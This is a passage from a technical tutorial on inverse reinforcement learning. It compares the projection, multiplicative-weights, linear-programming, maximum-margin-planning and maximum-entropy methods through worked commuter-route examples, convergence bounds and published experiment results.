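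Multiplying feature expectations by 1 − γ puts every entry between 0 and 1, which makes the numbers easier to read. For k = 64, γ = 0.99 and a normalised error of 0.01, the formula gives 640,000 × 8.76, or about 5.6 million rounds. Including the constants from the proof raises this to about 8.6 million. Each round includes a forward solve. Abbeel and Ng ran about 30 rounds in their experiments.

Part of the gap comes from the proof. The formula for the new distance implies that 1/r² grows by at least 1/D² every round, so r is at most D/√n after n rounds. This removes the logarithm and lowers the limit to 640,000 rounds. Zahavy and colleagues also remove the logarithm, using the known theory of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. Another part of the gap comes from the features. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, each state has exactly one of the 64 features, so the normalised entries always add up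 to 1, and two policies can be at most √2 apart instead of 8. This lowers the worst-case limit to 20,000 rounds.

How fast the projection method converges depends on where the expert's point lies. The commuter's point lies inside the square spanned by the four routes, and after the first two rounds the distance falls by a little more than half each round. Zahavy and colleagues note that an optimal expert's point lies on the boundary, where this steady decrease is not guaranteed.

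Suppose another commuter loves the bridge and doesn't care about the motorway. This commuter takes A and D equally often, so μ_E = (1, 0.5). The projection method starts from C, and its first round picks D and leaves C with a share of 25%. The forward solve then alternates between the correct routes, A and D, but the update can only shrink C's share, not remove it. After five rounds C still has 10% and the distance is 0.104. The max-margin method matches this commuter exactly in two rounds because it can drop C altogether. Zahavy and colleagues modify the projection method so that it can also take weight away from an earlier policy.

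### How many demonstrations it needs

The second theorem allows for the error in estimating μ_E. For the learner to come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to record

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

paths. Abbeel and Ng allot half of ε to the loop and the other half to the estimate, and use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of random samples strays from the true mean, for each feature in turn. For 64 features, a normalised error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the result is 12,800 × 7.85, or about 100,000 paths. The number of states appears in neither theorem, although it does affect the cost of each forward solve.

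Syed and Schapire prove a bound without the leading factor of k for their own algorithm and believe, after correspondence with Abbeel, that it also applies to the projection method. The factor can be dropped because the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the total weighted error is no larger than the largest error in any single feature. In the same example, about 14,000 paths are enough if the learner makes no other errors.

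The number of demonstrations is usually fixed, so *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) rearranges the theorem to bound the error for a given number. For a single path, 15 features and δ = 0.05, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the theorem guarantees only that the normalised error is at most about 14. Two policies can differ by at most 1 on this scale, so the guarantee is uninformative in this case.

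### The grid experiment

Abbeel and Ng's first experiment used a grid of 128 × 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks of 16 × 16, with one feature per block. The agent started in a random square and tried to move in one of the four compass directions, but 30% of the time the action failed and the agent moved at random. Each block had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward of random size. The expert followed the optimal policy.

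With μ_E known exactly, the two methods converged at similar speeds over 40 runs, and projection was slightly faster. Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of recorded paths from one to 100,000 and compared IRL with three policies that involve no reward:

- One copies the expert's action in any state that appears in the recordings and acts at random elsewhere.
- Another gives every state in a block the same action probabilities, equal to how often the expert took each action in that block.
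- The last always takes the expert's most common action in the block.

IRL came close to the expert's performance after a few paths, far fewer than the alternatives needed. It needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified which blocks had rewards. The two block-based policies beat plain copying at first but never matched the expert, because no policy that treats every square in a block the same way can.

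This comparison favors IRL in two ways. IRL planned with the exact transition probabilities, which the other policies did not use. The plotted performance is also that of the best policy on the final list, judged by the true reward, which a real user would not know. Even so, the difference between a few paths and 100,000 is very large.

For *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) wrote their own implementations of the projection and max-margin methods and tested them on 10 × 10 grids with five random features, usually with ten recorded paths of 100 steps. They found that projection needed less computation but was less reliable and needed more data, so they reported results only for max-margin. The slow dilution of a bad first policy may partly explain projection's weaknesses, though they don't analyse it.

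They also object that the guarantee holds only if the features are scaled correctly. Suppose the commuter's learner records each bridge crossing as 0.01 instead of 1, so that the target becomes (0.005, 0.3). From C, the first round picks D and gives it a share of 30%. The distance is now 0.002, so with ε = 0.01 the loop stops, even though the mixture crosses the bridge on 30% of trips and the commuter on 50%. If the commuter's true reward for a crossing is −1, the weight on the rescaled feature would have to be −100, but the theorems assume weights no larger than 1 in magnitude.

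Neu and Szepesvári tested max-margin with the features replaced by random linear combinations of them, which can still express the true reward. Its average error in reproducing the expert's actions rose from 0.047 to 0.070, a small increase compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.15 with the original features. Adding noise to the features had a clearer effect, raising the error to 0.247. The noisy features could no longer express the true reward exactly, and in Abbeel and Ng's theory the possible loss grows with this mismatch.

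### Five driving styles

For the second experiment, Abbeel and Ng built a simulator of a three-lane highway. The learner's car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the others. Its five actions are steering to each of the three lanes and driving off the road on the left or the right. Since it cannot brake, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five features record the car's position, and ten more record the distance to the nearest car in its lane, where a distance of zero means a collision.

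One of the two researchers drove in each of five styles for two minutes, which at ten samples a second gave a single path of 1,200 samples per style:

- *Nice* avoids collisions above all, and then prefers the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road.
- *Nasty* hits as many cars as possible.
- *Right lane nice* stays in the right lane but leaves the road to avoid hitting cars there.
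- *Right lane nasty* drives off the road on the right and comes back to hit cars in the right lane.
- *Middle lane* stays in the middle and ignores all other cars.

Abbeel and Ng ran the method for 30 rounds on each style, solving the forward problem on a discretised version of the simulator. For each style, they picked a policy by inspection from the list the method produced. They judged that the method reproduced every style. There was no true reward to score them against, but the policies' feature expectations can be compared with the expert's.

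| Style | Collisions, expert | Collisions, learner | Right lane, expert | Right lane, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.745 | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.291 | 0.267 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

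The expert's figures are all whole multiples of 1/1,200, which suggests that they are undiscounted shares of the recorded samples. The learner matches the expert closely for most driving styles and least closely for the nasty one, where it spent 32% of its time in the middle lane and the expert spent 47%.

The weights look sensible, as Abbeel and Ng note, although their theory gives no guarantees about them. Collisions have a negative weight in both nice styles, a positive weight in both nasty styles, and a weight near zero for the driver who ignored other cars. The finer preferences are less clear. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but the weights are almost equal, at 0.0078 for the middle lane and 0.0077 for the left.

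The nasty styles also illustrate a complaint by Syed and Schapire that the guarantee limits how much better than the expert the learner can do, as well as how much worse. If the driver had been trying to drive safely and had hit cars through lack of skill, the learner would have matched those collisions too.

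## Other ways to update the reward

To avoid copying an unskilled driver's collisions, a learner needs to know that collisions are bad. Syed and Schapire assume that the designer can give the sign of each feature's effect on the reward, such as that speed is good and collisions are bad, even if nobody can say how much each feature matters.

### A game between weights and policies

The designer first writes every feature so that more of it is better, for instance by replacing "collision" with "no collision". The true weights are then all at least zero, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to 1. They look for the mixture policy ψ that attains

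v* = max_ψ min_w w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E).

This is a zero-sum game. One player picks a policy to maximize the learner's lead over the expert, and the other picks the weights to minimize it. The second player does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the lead is smallest, so v* is the largest value that any mixture of policies can achieve for its smallest lead. This value is never negative, because copying the expert gives a lead of zero on every feature. If it is positive, the learner beats the expert on every feature, and therefore under every reward with the stated signs.

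Suppose the commuter's route B, which used only the motorway, has closed. The bridge charges a toll and the motorway saves time, so the features are now avoiding the bridge and using the motorway. Route A scores (0, 0), C scores (1, 0) and D scores (0, 1). The commuter still crosses the bridge on half of the trips and uses the motorway on 30%, so μ_E = (0.5, 0.3). With B closed, the only mix of routes that gives these averages is 20% A, 50% C and 30% D. A is a worse choice than C or D, each of which is better on one feature and no worse on the other.

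Syed and Schapire's multiplicative-weights method finds the improvement as follows.

1. Start with equal weights, 1/k for each of the k features.
2. Solve the forward problem for w·φ(s) and compute the resulting policy's feature expectations μ.
3. Multiply each weight wᵢ by β raised to the power μᵢ − μ_E,i, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, and return a mixture that gives each round's policy a share of 1/T.

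The number β lies between 0 and 1, so a feature loses weight when the new policy scores higher than the expert on it and gains weight when the policy scores lower. Syed and Schapire set β to 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)) and also multiply the exponent by (1−γ)/4. The table uses β = 0.8 without that factor, and the tie in the first round goes to C.

| Round | Weights | Best route | Total lead so far |
|---|---|---|---|
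| 1 | (0.500, 0.500) | C | (0.5, −0.3) |
| 2 | (0.456, 0.544) | D | (0, 0.4) |
| 3 | (0.522, 0.478) | C | (0.5, 0.1) |
| 4 | (0.478, 0.522) | D | (0, 0.8) |
| 5 | (0.544, 0.456) | C | (0.5, 0.5) |

The returned mixture is 60% C and 40% D. It avoids the bridge on 60% of trips and uses the motorway on 40%, an improvement of 10 percentage points on each feature. No mixture improves both features by more than that. The improvement depends on the signs being right. If the commuter enjoys the view from the bridge and cares about nothing else, the learner does worse, because it crosses the bridge on 40% of trips instead of 50%.

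When the sign of a feature is uncertain, the designer can include both the feature and its negative. If the learner then exceeds the expert on one, it falls short on the other by the same amount. Doing this for every feature makes v* zero, and the learner goes back to matching the expert.

### What the game guarantees

With high probability, given enough demonstrations, the mixture's value is at least the expert's value plus v* minus ε, provided that the number of rounds satisfies

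T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1−γ))²).

Here ε′ is a third of what remains of ε after subtracting four weighted errors. Any shortfall in the forward solver's policy has weight 1. The error in computing that policy's feature expectations and the error from cutting the expert's paths short each have weight 2. The error from treating the reward as linear in the features has weight 2/(1−γ), which is 200 for γ = 0.99.

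The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's theorem. For 64 features and a normalised error of 0.01, the formula gives about 1.7 million rounds if the other errors are zero. This is a fifth of the 8.6 million from Abbeel and Ng's proof, but more than the 640,000 from the sharper analysis of the projection method. Multiplicative weights has the lower limit when there are many features. For 10,000 features, its limit is 3.7 million rounds, compared with 100 million for projection.

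Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
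| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Multiplicative weights, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad expert tried to hit cars and leave the road. Projection copied this driver exactly, while multiplicative weights got the same results as it did without an expert. To run the method without an expert, Syed and Schapire set μ_E to zero, so that it looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable weights. The fast expert already drives at top speed, so no policy can beat it on that feature and v* is zero. The learner is therefore only guaranteed to match this expert, but it had fewer than half as many collisions.

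Syed and Schapire also sketch a version for unknown transition probabilities. It estimates them from the expert's paths and treats every rarely visited state-action pair as leading to a dead end, which steers the learner away from situations it has little data on.

### One linear program over visit rates

Multiplicative weights still needs a forward solve in every round. Syed and Schapire, with Michael Bowling, removed the loop in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008). Their unknowns are the visit rates x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Visit rates have to satisfy the flow constraints

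Σₐ x(s, a) = d₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} P(s | s′, a) x(s′, a) for every state s, and x(s, a) ≥ 0,

where d₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left side counts visits to s, and the right side adds up the starts there and the discounted arrivals from elsewhere.

For the courier whose lay-by road is blocked one time in five, let N be the visit rate for taking the near road from the depot, and L the visit rate for trying the lay-by road. A blocked courier returns to the depot one step later, so N + L = 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × L. If the courier always tries the lay-by road, N = 0 and L = 1.220. The lay-by then gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.220 = 0.878 visits, and the far job gets 0.790. At a reward of 5, the far job contributes 3.951, which matches the result of value iteration.

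To turn visit rates into a policy, divide each one by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b).

Syed, Bowling and Schapire prove that every solution of the flow constraints consists of the visit rates of exactly this policy, which is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. The same division converts a mixture of policies into a stationary policy. If the courier always takes the near road on half of all days and always tries the lay-by road on the rest, the average rates are N = 0.5 and L = 0.610. The stationary policy with the same value therefore takes the near road 45% of the time and tries the lay-by road 55% of the time. The split is uneven because a blocked courier chooses again.

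Since feature expectations are sums of visit rates multiplied by features, the whole game becomes one linear program:

maximise B subject to Σ_{s,a} φᵢ(s) x(s, a) − μ_E,i ≥ B for every feature i, and to the flow constraints.

The commuter makes one decision, so the flow constraints only require the shares of A, C and D to add up to 1. The leads are C − 0.5 and D − 0.3, and the solver returns C = 0.6, D = 0.4 and B = 0.1, the same answer the game reached in five rounds. The solver's multipliers for the feature constraints are the game's worst-case weights, here (0.5, 0.5), even though the weights are not among the program's unknowns.

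Without those constraints, and with a known reward to maximise, this would be a standard linear program for a single forward problem. Syed, Bowling and Schapire timed the constrained program against multiplicative weights with three inner solvers: value iteration, policy iteration (which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it) and a linear program. The experts were optimal, and the table gives the average time in seconds that an ordinary desktop computer took to reach 95% of the expert's value.

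| Grid | Features | Game, value iteration | Game, policy iteration | Game, linear program inside | Single linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

The single program was always the fastest, but the size of its advantage depended mostly on the number of features. With 2,304 features, it was 126 times as fast as the game with policy iteration. On the largest grid, with 64 features, it was only 2.5 times as fast. Part of the larger gap arose because the game computed each feature's expectation separately when it used value iteration or policy iteration. The version with a linear program inside computed them all from the visit rates, and its time on the 48 × 48 grid rose by less than half as the number of features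 grew.

The single linear program did worse than the game when the expert was poor. Syed, Bowling and Schapire built three expert drivers, each optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two, and scored the learned policies under 10,000 random sets of weights. When the expert was the driver best at avoiding collisions, the average value was 6.32 for the expert, 7.26 for the linear program's policy and 8.76 for the game's policy. The other two drivers gave the same ranking.

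They suggest that the linear program breaks ties badly. Suppose route B, which avoids the toll bridge and uses the motorway, is open again, and the commuter always takes route D, which uses both. No route can use the motorway more often than the commuter does, so the smallest lead can be at most zero, and both routes attain that. The solver may return D, although B is better. Multiplicative weights always chooses B, because the weight on avoiding the bridge shrinks but never reaches zero. A second linear program could break the tie by maximising the sum of the leads while holding the smallest one at its best value.

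The flow constraints are still used when the expert is imperfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses them to define the set of achievable visit rates, and measures how far a demonstrator falls short of the best rates in that set.

### A margin that grows with the difference

The game and the linear program return a policy for a single MDP. A robot that crosses new terrain every day needs a reward it can plan with on any map. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) learns such a reward from examples that may each have a different map, start and goal.

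Let yᵢ be the demonstrated path in example i, and let f(y) be the total of each feature along a path y. The loss Lᵢ(y) measures how far y differs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the states on y that yᵢ doesn't visit. Ratliff and colleagues ask for weights such that

w·f(yᵢ) ≥ w·f(y) + Lᵢ(y) for every path y.

A path that differs in one state has to score at least 1 less than the demonstration, and a path that differs in 50 states at least 50 less. Often no weights achieve this, so the method charges for the shortfall and minimises

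c(w) = (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ [ max_y ( w·f(y) + Lᵢ(y) ) − w·f(yᵢ) ].

The term with λ keeps the weights small. (Ratliff and colleagues also allow a squared shortfall, which they used in their experiments, and a separate scale for each example.)

To find the path yᵢ* that attains the maximum, the learner solves a forward problem in which every state off the demonstrated path earns a bonus equal to its loss. The bonus makes wrong paths more attractive, so the demonstration has to win by a clear margin. The objective has kinks where the best path changes, and ordinary gradients don't exist there. The learner therefore uses a subgradient, the slope of one of the pieces that meet at the kink, and takes a step of size η:

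w ← w − η [ λw + (1/n) Σᵢ ( f(yᵢ*) − f(yᵢ) ) ].

In this example, a commuter always takes route A, all four routes are open, and the features are the original two, crossing the bridge and using the motorway. The loss counts how many of these two choices differ from A's, so it is 1 for C and D and 2 for B. At w = (0, 0), B has the highest score once the loss is added. A step of size 1, ignoring λ, adds A's features and subtracts B's, giving w = (1, −1). Now A scores 1, C and D score 0, and B scores −1. A leads each other route by exactly that route's loss, so the first step removes the whole shortfall. The margin also rules out the zero reward, under which A would only tie with the others.

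Ziebart and colleagues object that the method has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They say this happens often, either because people behave imperfectly or because the planner's states leave out something people care about. The commuter who crosses the bridge on half of the trips and uses the motorway on 30% is such a case. For any λ up to 0.4, the objective is lowest at w = (0, −1), because the trips with and without the bridge cancel out and the 70% without the motorway outweigh the 30% with it. A planner with these weights never uses the motorway, and the bridge doesn't affect its choice of route.

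This is a serious fault in a model that has to predict what the commuter will do, and Ziebart and colleagues' method predicted taxi routes better. It matters less for a robot that needs one sensible route. Ratliff and colleagues set out to imitate behaviour and do not claim that the expert has a true reward. Their method lacks Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the learner's value will be close to the expert's.

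The guarantees concern the optimisation. With a small constant step size η, the weights approach the minimum at a steady percentage rate but may stop short of it by up to √(η/λ) times the largest subgradient. Steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t reach the minimum, but more slowly. The learner can also update after each new planning problem. If some weights satisfy every margin, the total loss over n problems then grows roughly as √(n ln n), so the average loss per problem tends to zero.

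The objective can also be written as one quadratic program by replacing the search over paths with inequalities on state values. In *Robot Learning*, Oh works through the derivation. The program has at least one inequality per state-action pair in every example, and Ratliff and colleagues note that solving it is at least as hard as solving the linear program for a single MDP. The subgradient version can use any fast planner. Ratliff and colleagues used A*, a shortest-path search that needs positive costs. If the features are non-negative, the learner can ensure positive costs by setting any weight with the wrong sign to zero after each step.

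The first experiment in "Maximum Margin Planning" used costs learned from one path drawn on a satellite image to plan in a different region. A path along a road produced a planner that followed roads, and a path through trees produced one that stayed hidden. A second experiment used laser measurements taken from a helicopter. For comparison, a classifier trained to predict the next step directly was right 70–85% of the time, but its complete paths matched the demonstrations poorly. Costs learned from regions that a person had labelled as low, medium or high also produced worse paths than maximum margin planning, even though the labeller had already seen the maps learned by that method.

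Irrelevant features are a weakness of both maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's method. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested several methods on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. For a law-abiding driver, maximum margin planning had a misprediction rate of 27.0%, compared with 38.6% for Abbeel and Ng's method and 42.7% for a random policy. Both learned policies drove at an average speed of about 1, while the expert averaged 2.4.

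*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) extends maximum margin planning with boosting, which builds new features from existing ones. Boosting didn't help in Levine and colleagues' test, where the boosted version had a misprediction rate of 27.2%. The rate fell to 24.1% when the boosted version started with only a relevant speed feature. Levine and colleagues' own method, which selects features, reached 22.9%.

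### The projection method as Frank-Wolfe

These updates have more in common than their derivations suggest. Neu and Szepesvári (2008), in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write them in one notation and show that each is driven by the difference between the expert's feature expectations and those of the latest policy. Multiplicative weights puts this difference in an exponent, and maximum margin planning adds it to the weights. The projection update can be rewritten as

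w ← w + α(μ_E − μ_new) − αw,

which is a maximum-margin step with no loss, λ = 1 and a step size of α.

Neu and Szepesvári compared the methods on parsing, the task of finding a sentence's grammatical structure, by treating the construction of a parse tree as an MDP. In experiments that took about 30,000 hours of processor time, maximum margin planning did significantly better than projection and multiplicative weights, whose results were indistinguishable. But a parser has to return the same tree every time, so they used a single policy instead of a mixture, and the guarantees for projection and multiplicative weights didn't apply.

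The Frank-Wolfe reading of the projection method suggests a way to speed it up. Zahavy and colleagues write the task as minimising

h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖²

over the region K of all feature expectations that mixtures can reach. At the current mixture μ̄ the gradient is μ̄ − μ_E, which is −w, so the forward solve for w·φ(s) finds the point of K that lies furthest in the downhill direction, as Frank-Wolfe requires. Despite its name, the projection method never has to project onto K, which would require the feature expectations of every deterministic policy.

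The main gain from this view is the away step, which reduces an earlier policy's share in μ̄. In each round, the learner still solves the forward problem and also finds the listed policy μⱼ that scores worst under w. If w·(μ̄ − μⱼ) is larger than w·(μ_new − μ̄), it moves μ̄ directly away from μⱼ, stopping where h is lowest or where μⱼ's share reaches zero.

For the commuter who uses A and D equally often, again starting from C, the first two rounds with away steps are the same as before and leave C with 15%. The third round moves away from C and reduces its share to 1.2%. The fourth adds more of A, and the fifth moves away from C again. C's share is then 0.2% and the distance is 0.005, compared with 10% and 0.104 for the plain method.

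Zahavy and colleagues prove that h falls by at least a fixed percentage per round on average, so the number of rounds grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². They note that methods like multiplicative weights cannot improve on 1/ε². The bound is

h after t rounds ≤ h at the start × exp(−ρt), with ρ = (1−γ)²C²/(8k),

where C, the facial distance, is the smallest gap between any face of K and the corners that aren't on that face. For the commuter's square of routes, C is 0.707 and the undiscounted version of the formula gives ρ = 1/32, a decrease of about 3% per round.

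In a large MDP, C can be very small. With 64 features and a normalised facial distance of 0.01, this bound is 68 million rounds for an error of 0.01, compared with 640,000 for the plain method. The logarithmic rate is therefore useful mainly when ε is very small or K has no narrow corners. Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to bound C from the properties of the MDP.

In their experiments on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator, away steps clearly reduced the error faster, and the difference grew with more computation for the forward solver. They also analyse a version for learners that can only estimate feature expectations by simulation. It keeps the plain method's convergence rate, but the number of simulated paths per round grows with the square of the round number.

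*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) identifies Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method as the fully corrective form of Frank-Wolfe, which recalculates all the shares in every round. This method has a better theoretical convergence rate than projection, although projection was slightly faster on Abbeel and Ng's grid.

### Which method suits which task

| Task | Method | Forward problems | Output |
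|---|---|---|---|
| The signs of the features are known and the expert may be poor | Multiplicative weights | One per round | Mixture policy |
| The MDP is small enough for a linear-program solver, there are many features, and the expert is good | Linear program over visit rates | None | Stationary policy |
| The reward must work on new maps, a fast planner exists, and the demonstrations are consistent | Maximum margin planning | One per example per step | Reward weights |
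| The signs are unknown and the match must be very close | Projection with away steps | One per round | Mixture policy |

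## Choosing among matching solutions by maximum entropy

The projection and max-margin methods return whichever matching mixture their search reaches first. In the commuter example, this put route D's share at either about 30% or 0%. Ziebart and colleagues instead choose the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among all those matching the expert's feature expectations.

### Entropy

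Entropy measures how unpredictable a random outcome is. If an event has probability p, its surprise is −ln p, which is 0 for a certainty, 0.69 for a fair coin landing heads and 2.30 for a one-in-ten event. The entropy of a distribution P is its average surprise,

H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and an outcome with probability zero adds nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A commuter who always takes the same route has an entropy of 0. One who picks among four routes with equal probability has ln 4 = 1.386 nats, the most that four outcomes allow.

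The commuter in the running example crosses the bridge on half of the trips and uses the motorway on 30%. Given these totals, route D, which uses both, could account for anywhere from 0 to 30% of the trips.

| Share of D | A (bridge only) | B (motorway only) | C (neither) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.030 |
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 1.280 |
| 15% | 35% | 15% | 35% | 1.304 |
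| 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% | 1.030 |

The peak is at 15%, which is 50% of 30%. This is the share D would have if the commuter decided about the bridge and the motorway independently.

### Why the highest entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the rule in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957) as a general way to assign probabilities from partial knowledge, and described the result as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". A share of 0% or 30% for D implies a link between the commuter's use of the bridge and their use of the motorway, but the two totals contain no evidence of one.

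Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, supports this with a counting argument. Suppose the commuter makes 20 trips, 10 over the bridge and 6 on the motorway. A record with 7 trips on A, 3 on B, 7 on C and 3 on D can occur in 2.66 billion different orders. A record with 10 on A, 6 on B, 4 on C and none on D can occur in only 38.8 million, about 69 times fewer. For the same shares over 200 trips, the ratio is more than 10²². If every order that fits the totals is equally likely, a long record will almost certainly have shares close to the maximum-entropy ones.

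Jaynes states that the maximum-entropy prediction holds only if the constraints include everything that shapes the outcomes. When outcomes keep differing from the prediction over a long record, a constraint is missing. His example is the physics of around 1900, when real systems had less entropy than the theory predicted. The missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels.

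Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, set out a different argument, based on a game. A forecaster announces a probability q for each route. An opponent then chooses the true shares from among those that fit the totals, and the forecaster pays the average of −ln q over the trips, a penalty known as log loss. (Doyle (1982), in *Why maximize entropy?*, casts God as the opponent.)

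If the forecaster announces 35% each for A and C and 15% each for B and D, the loss is 1.050 on trips that avoid the motorway and 1.897 on trips that use it. The opponent cannot change the 70–30 split between these trips, so the average loss is 1.304 whatever D's true share is. Announcing the 10% row of the table instead gives an average loss of 1.182 if D's share is zero but 1.476 if it is 30%. Announcing 0% for D gives an infinite loss the first time the commuter takes it.

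Every announcement has a worst-case average loss of at least 1.304, because the opponent can always choose the maximum-entropy shares, and the lowest possible average loss against any shares is their entropy. The same proof works for other problems because the maximum-entropy forecast has the same expected loss against every distribution that meets the constraints.

Neither argument is a conclusive reason to accept the rule. A commuter isn't trying to make the forecaster do badly, and someone who cares about a different penalty may prefer a different forecast. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether the principle is right. They note that worst-case reasoning has problems, and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in.

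### Deriving the path distribution

Assume that transitions are deterministic, so that the start and the agent's actions settle the whole path. Let f(y) again be the total of each feature along a path y. The problem is to

maximise −Σ P(y) ln P(y) subject to Σ P(y) f(y) = μ_E and Σ P(y) = 1,

with every sum running over all possible paths. The standard tool for this is the Lagrange multiplier, a price on breaking a constraint. With one multiplier in the vector w for each feature and another, λ, for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, the objective becomes

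−Σ P(y) ln P(y) + w·(Σ P(y) f(y) − μ_E) + λ(Σ P(y) − 1).

At the maximum, a small change in any single P(y) must leave this expression level. Setting its derivative with respect to P(y) to zero gives

−ln P(y) − 1 + w·f(y) + λ = 0, and therefore P(y) = exp(w·f(y)) · exp(λ − 1).

The factor exp(λ − 1) is the same for every path, so its only job is to make the probabilities sum to 1. Writing it as 1/Z gives the model of Ziebart and colleagues:

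P(y) = exp(w·f(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(w·f(y′)) over all paths y′.

Z is the partition function. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) applies the same steps to a more general problem, in which the learner's distribution over paths stays as close as possible to a reference distribution that depends on the transition probabilities. With deterministic transitions and one starting state, the reference distribution gives every path equal weight, and the general solution reduces to the one above.

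The problem specified only feature totals to match, but its multipliers w can serve as reward weights. This is because w·f(y) is the total reward of the path y under a linear reward with weights w. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and each additional unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as probable.

The multipliers also measure how the highest attainable entropy depends on the feature targets. Raising a feature's target by a small amount changes that entropy by minus the feature's weight times the amount. A negative weight means the expert does less of something than an indifferent agent would, and raising the target would make the behaviour less predictable.

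### Solving the four routes

Let b be the weight on the bridge and m the weight on the motorway. Routes A, B, C and D have rewards b, m, 0 and b + m, so

Z = eᵇ + eᵐ + 1 + eᵇ⁺ᵐ = (1 + eᵇ)(1 + eᵐ).

Z splits into two factors, so we can solve for b and m separately. The model's bridge share is eᵇ/(1 + eᵇ), which equals 0.5 when b = 0. Its motorway share is eᵐ/(1 + eᵐ), which equals 0.3 when m = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847.

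| Route | Reward w·f | exp(w·f) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| B | −0.847 | 0.429 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| D | −0.847 | 0.429 | 0.15 |

The exponentials add up to Z = 2.857. The weight on the bridge is zero because two of the four routes cross it, so an indifferent commuter would also cross it half the time. Jaynes notes that a constraint always gets a multiplier of zero when the rest of the model already predicts it.

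Suppose a long record of the commuter's trips showed D at 25% instead of 15%, with the totals unchanged. The missing constraint might be that the bridge leads straight onto the motorway. The learner can add a third feature that marks trips that use both, and the weights become −0.588 for the bridge, −2.197 for the motorway and 2.197 for the combination. The model then reproduces all four shares. In a real road network nobody can add a feature for every combination, so the choice of features still determines which patterns the model can learn.

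### Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood

Most problems don't split up so neatly, and the learner has to search for the weights. It can do so by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. Taking the logarithm of the path distribution and averaging over the recorded paths gives

L(w) = w·μ_E − ln Z(w).

The derivative of ln Z with respect to the weight wᵢ is Σ P(y) fᵢ(y), the model's own expectation of feature i. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

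∇L(w) = μ_E − Σ P(y) f(y),

the expert's feature counts minus the model's. It is zero exactly when the two match, so maximising the likelihood within this family leads to the same weights as maximising entropy subject to matching. At those weights the average log-likelihood is −1.304 for the commuter, which is minus the entropy.

The search has no false peaks. The matrix of second derivatives of ln Z is the covariance matrix of the features under the model, and a covariance matrix never curves downwards in any direction. So ln Z is convex and L is concave. (Ziebart and colleagues, and Snoswell and colleagues, call the log-likelihood itself convex. They mean its negative.)

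Two gradient steps of size 4, starting from zero weights, bring the commuter's model close to the answer. A feature that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of at most ¼, and the two features are independent in this model, so a step of this size cannot overshoot on either one.

| | Weights | Model's feature counts | Gradient | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, −0.2) | −1.3863 |
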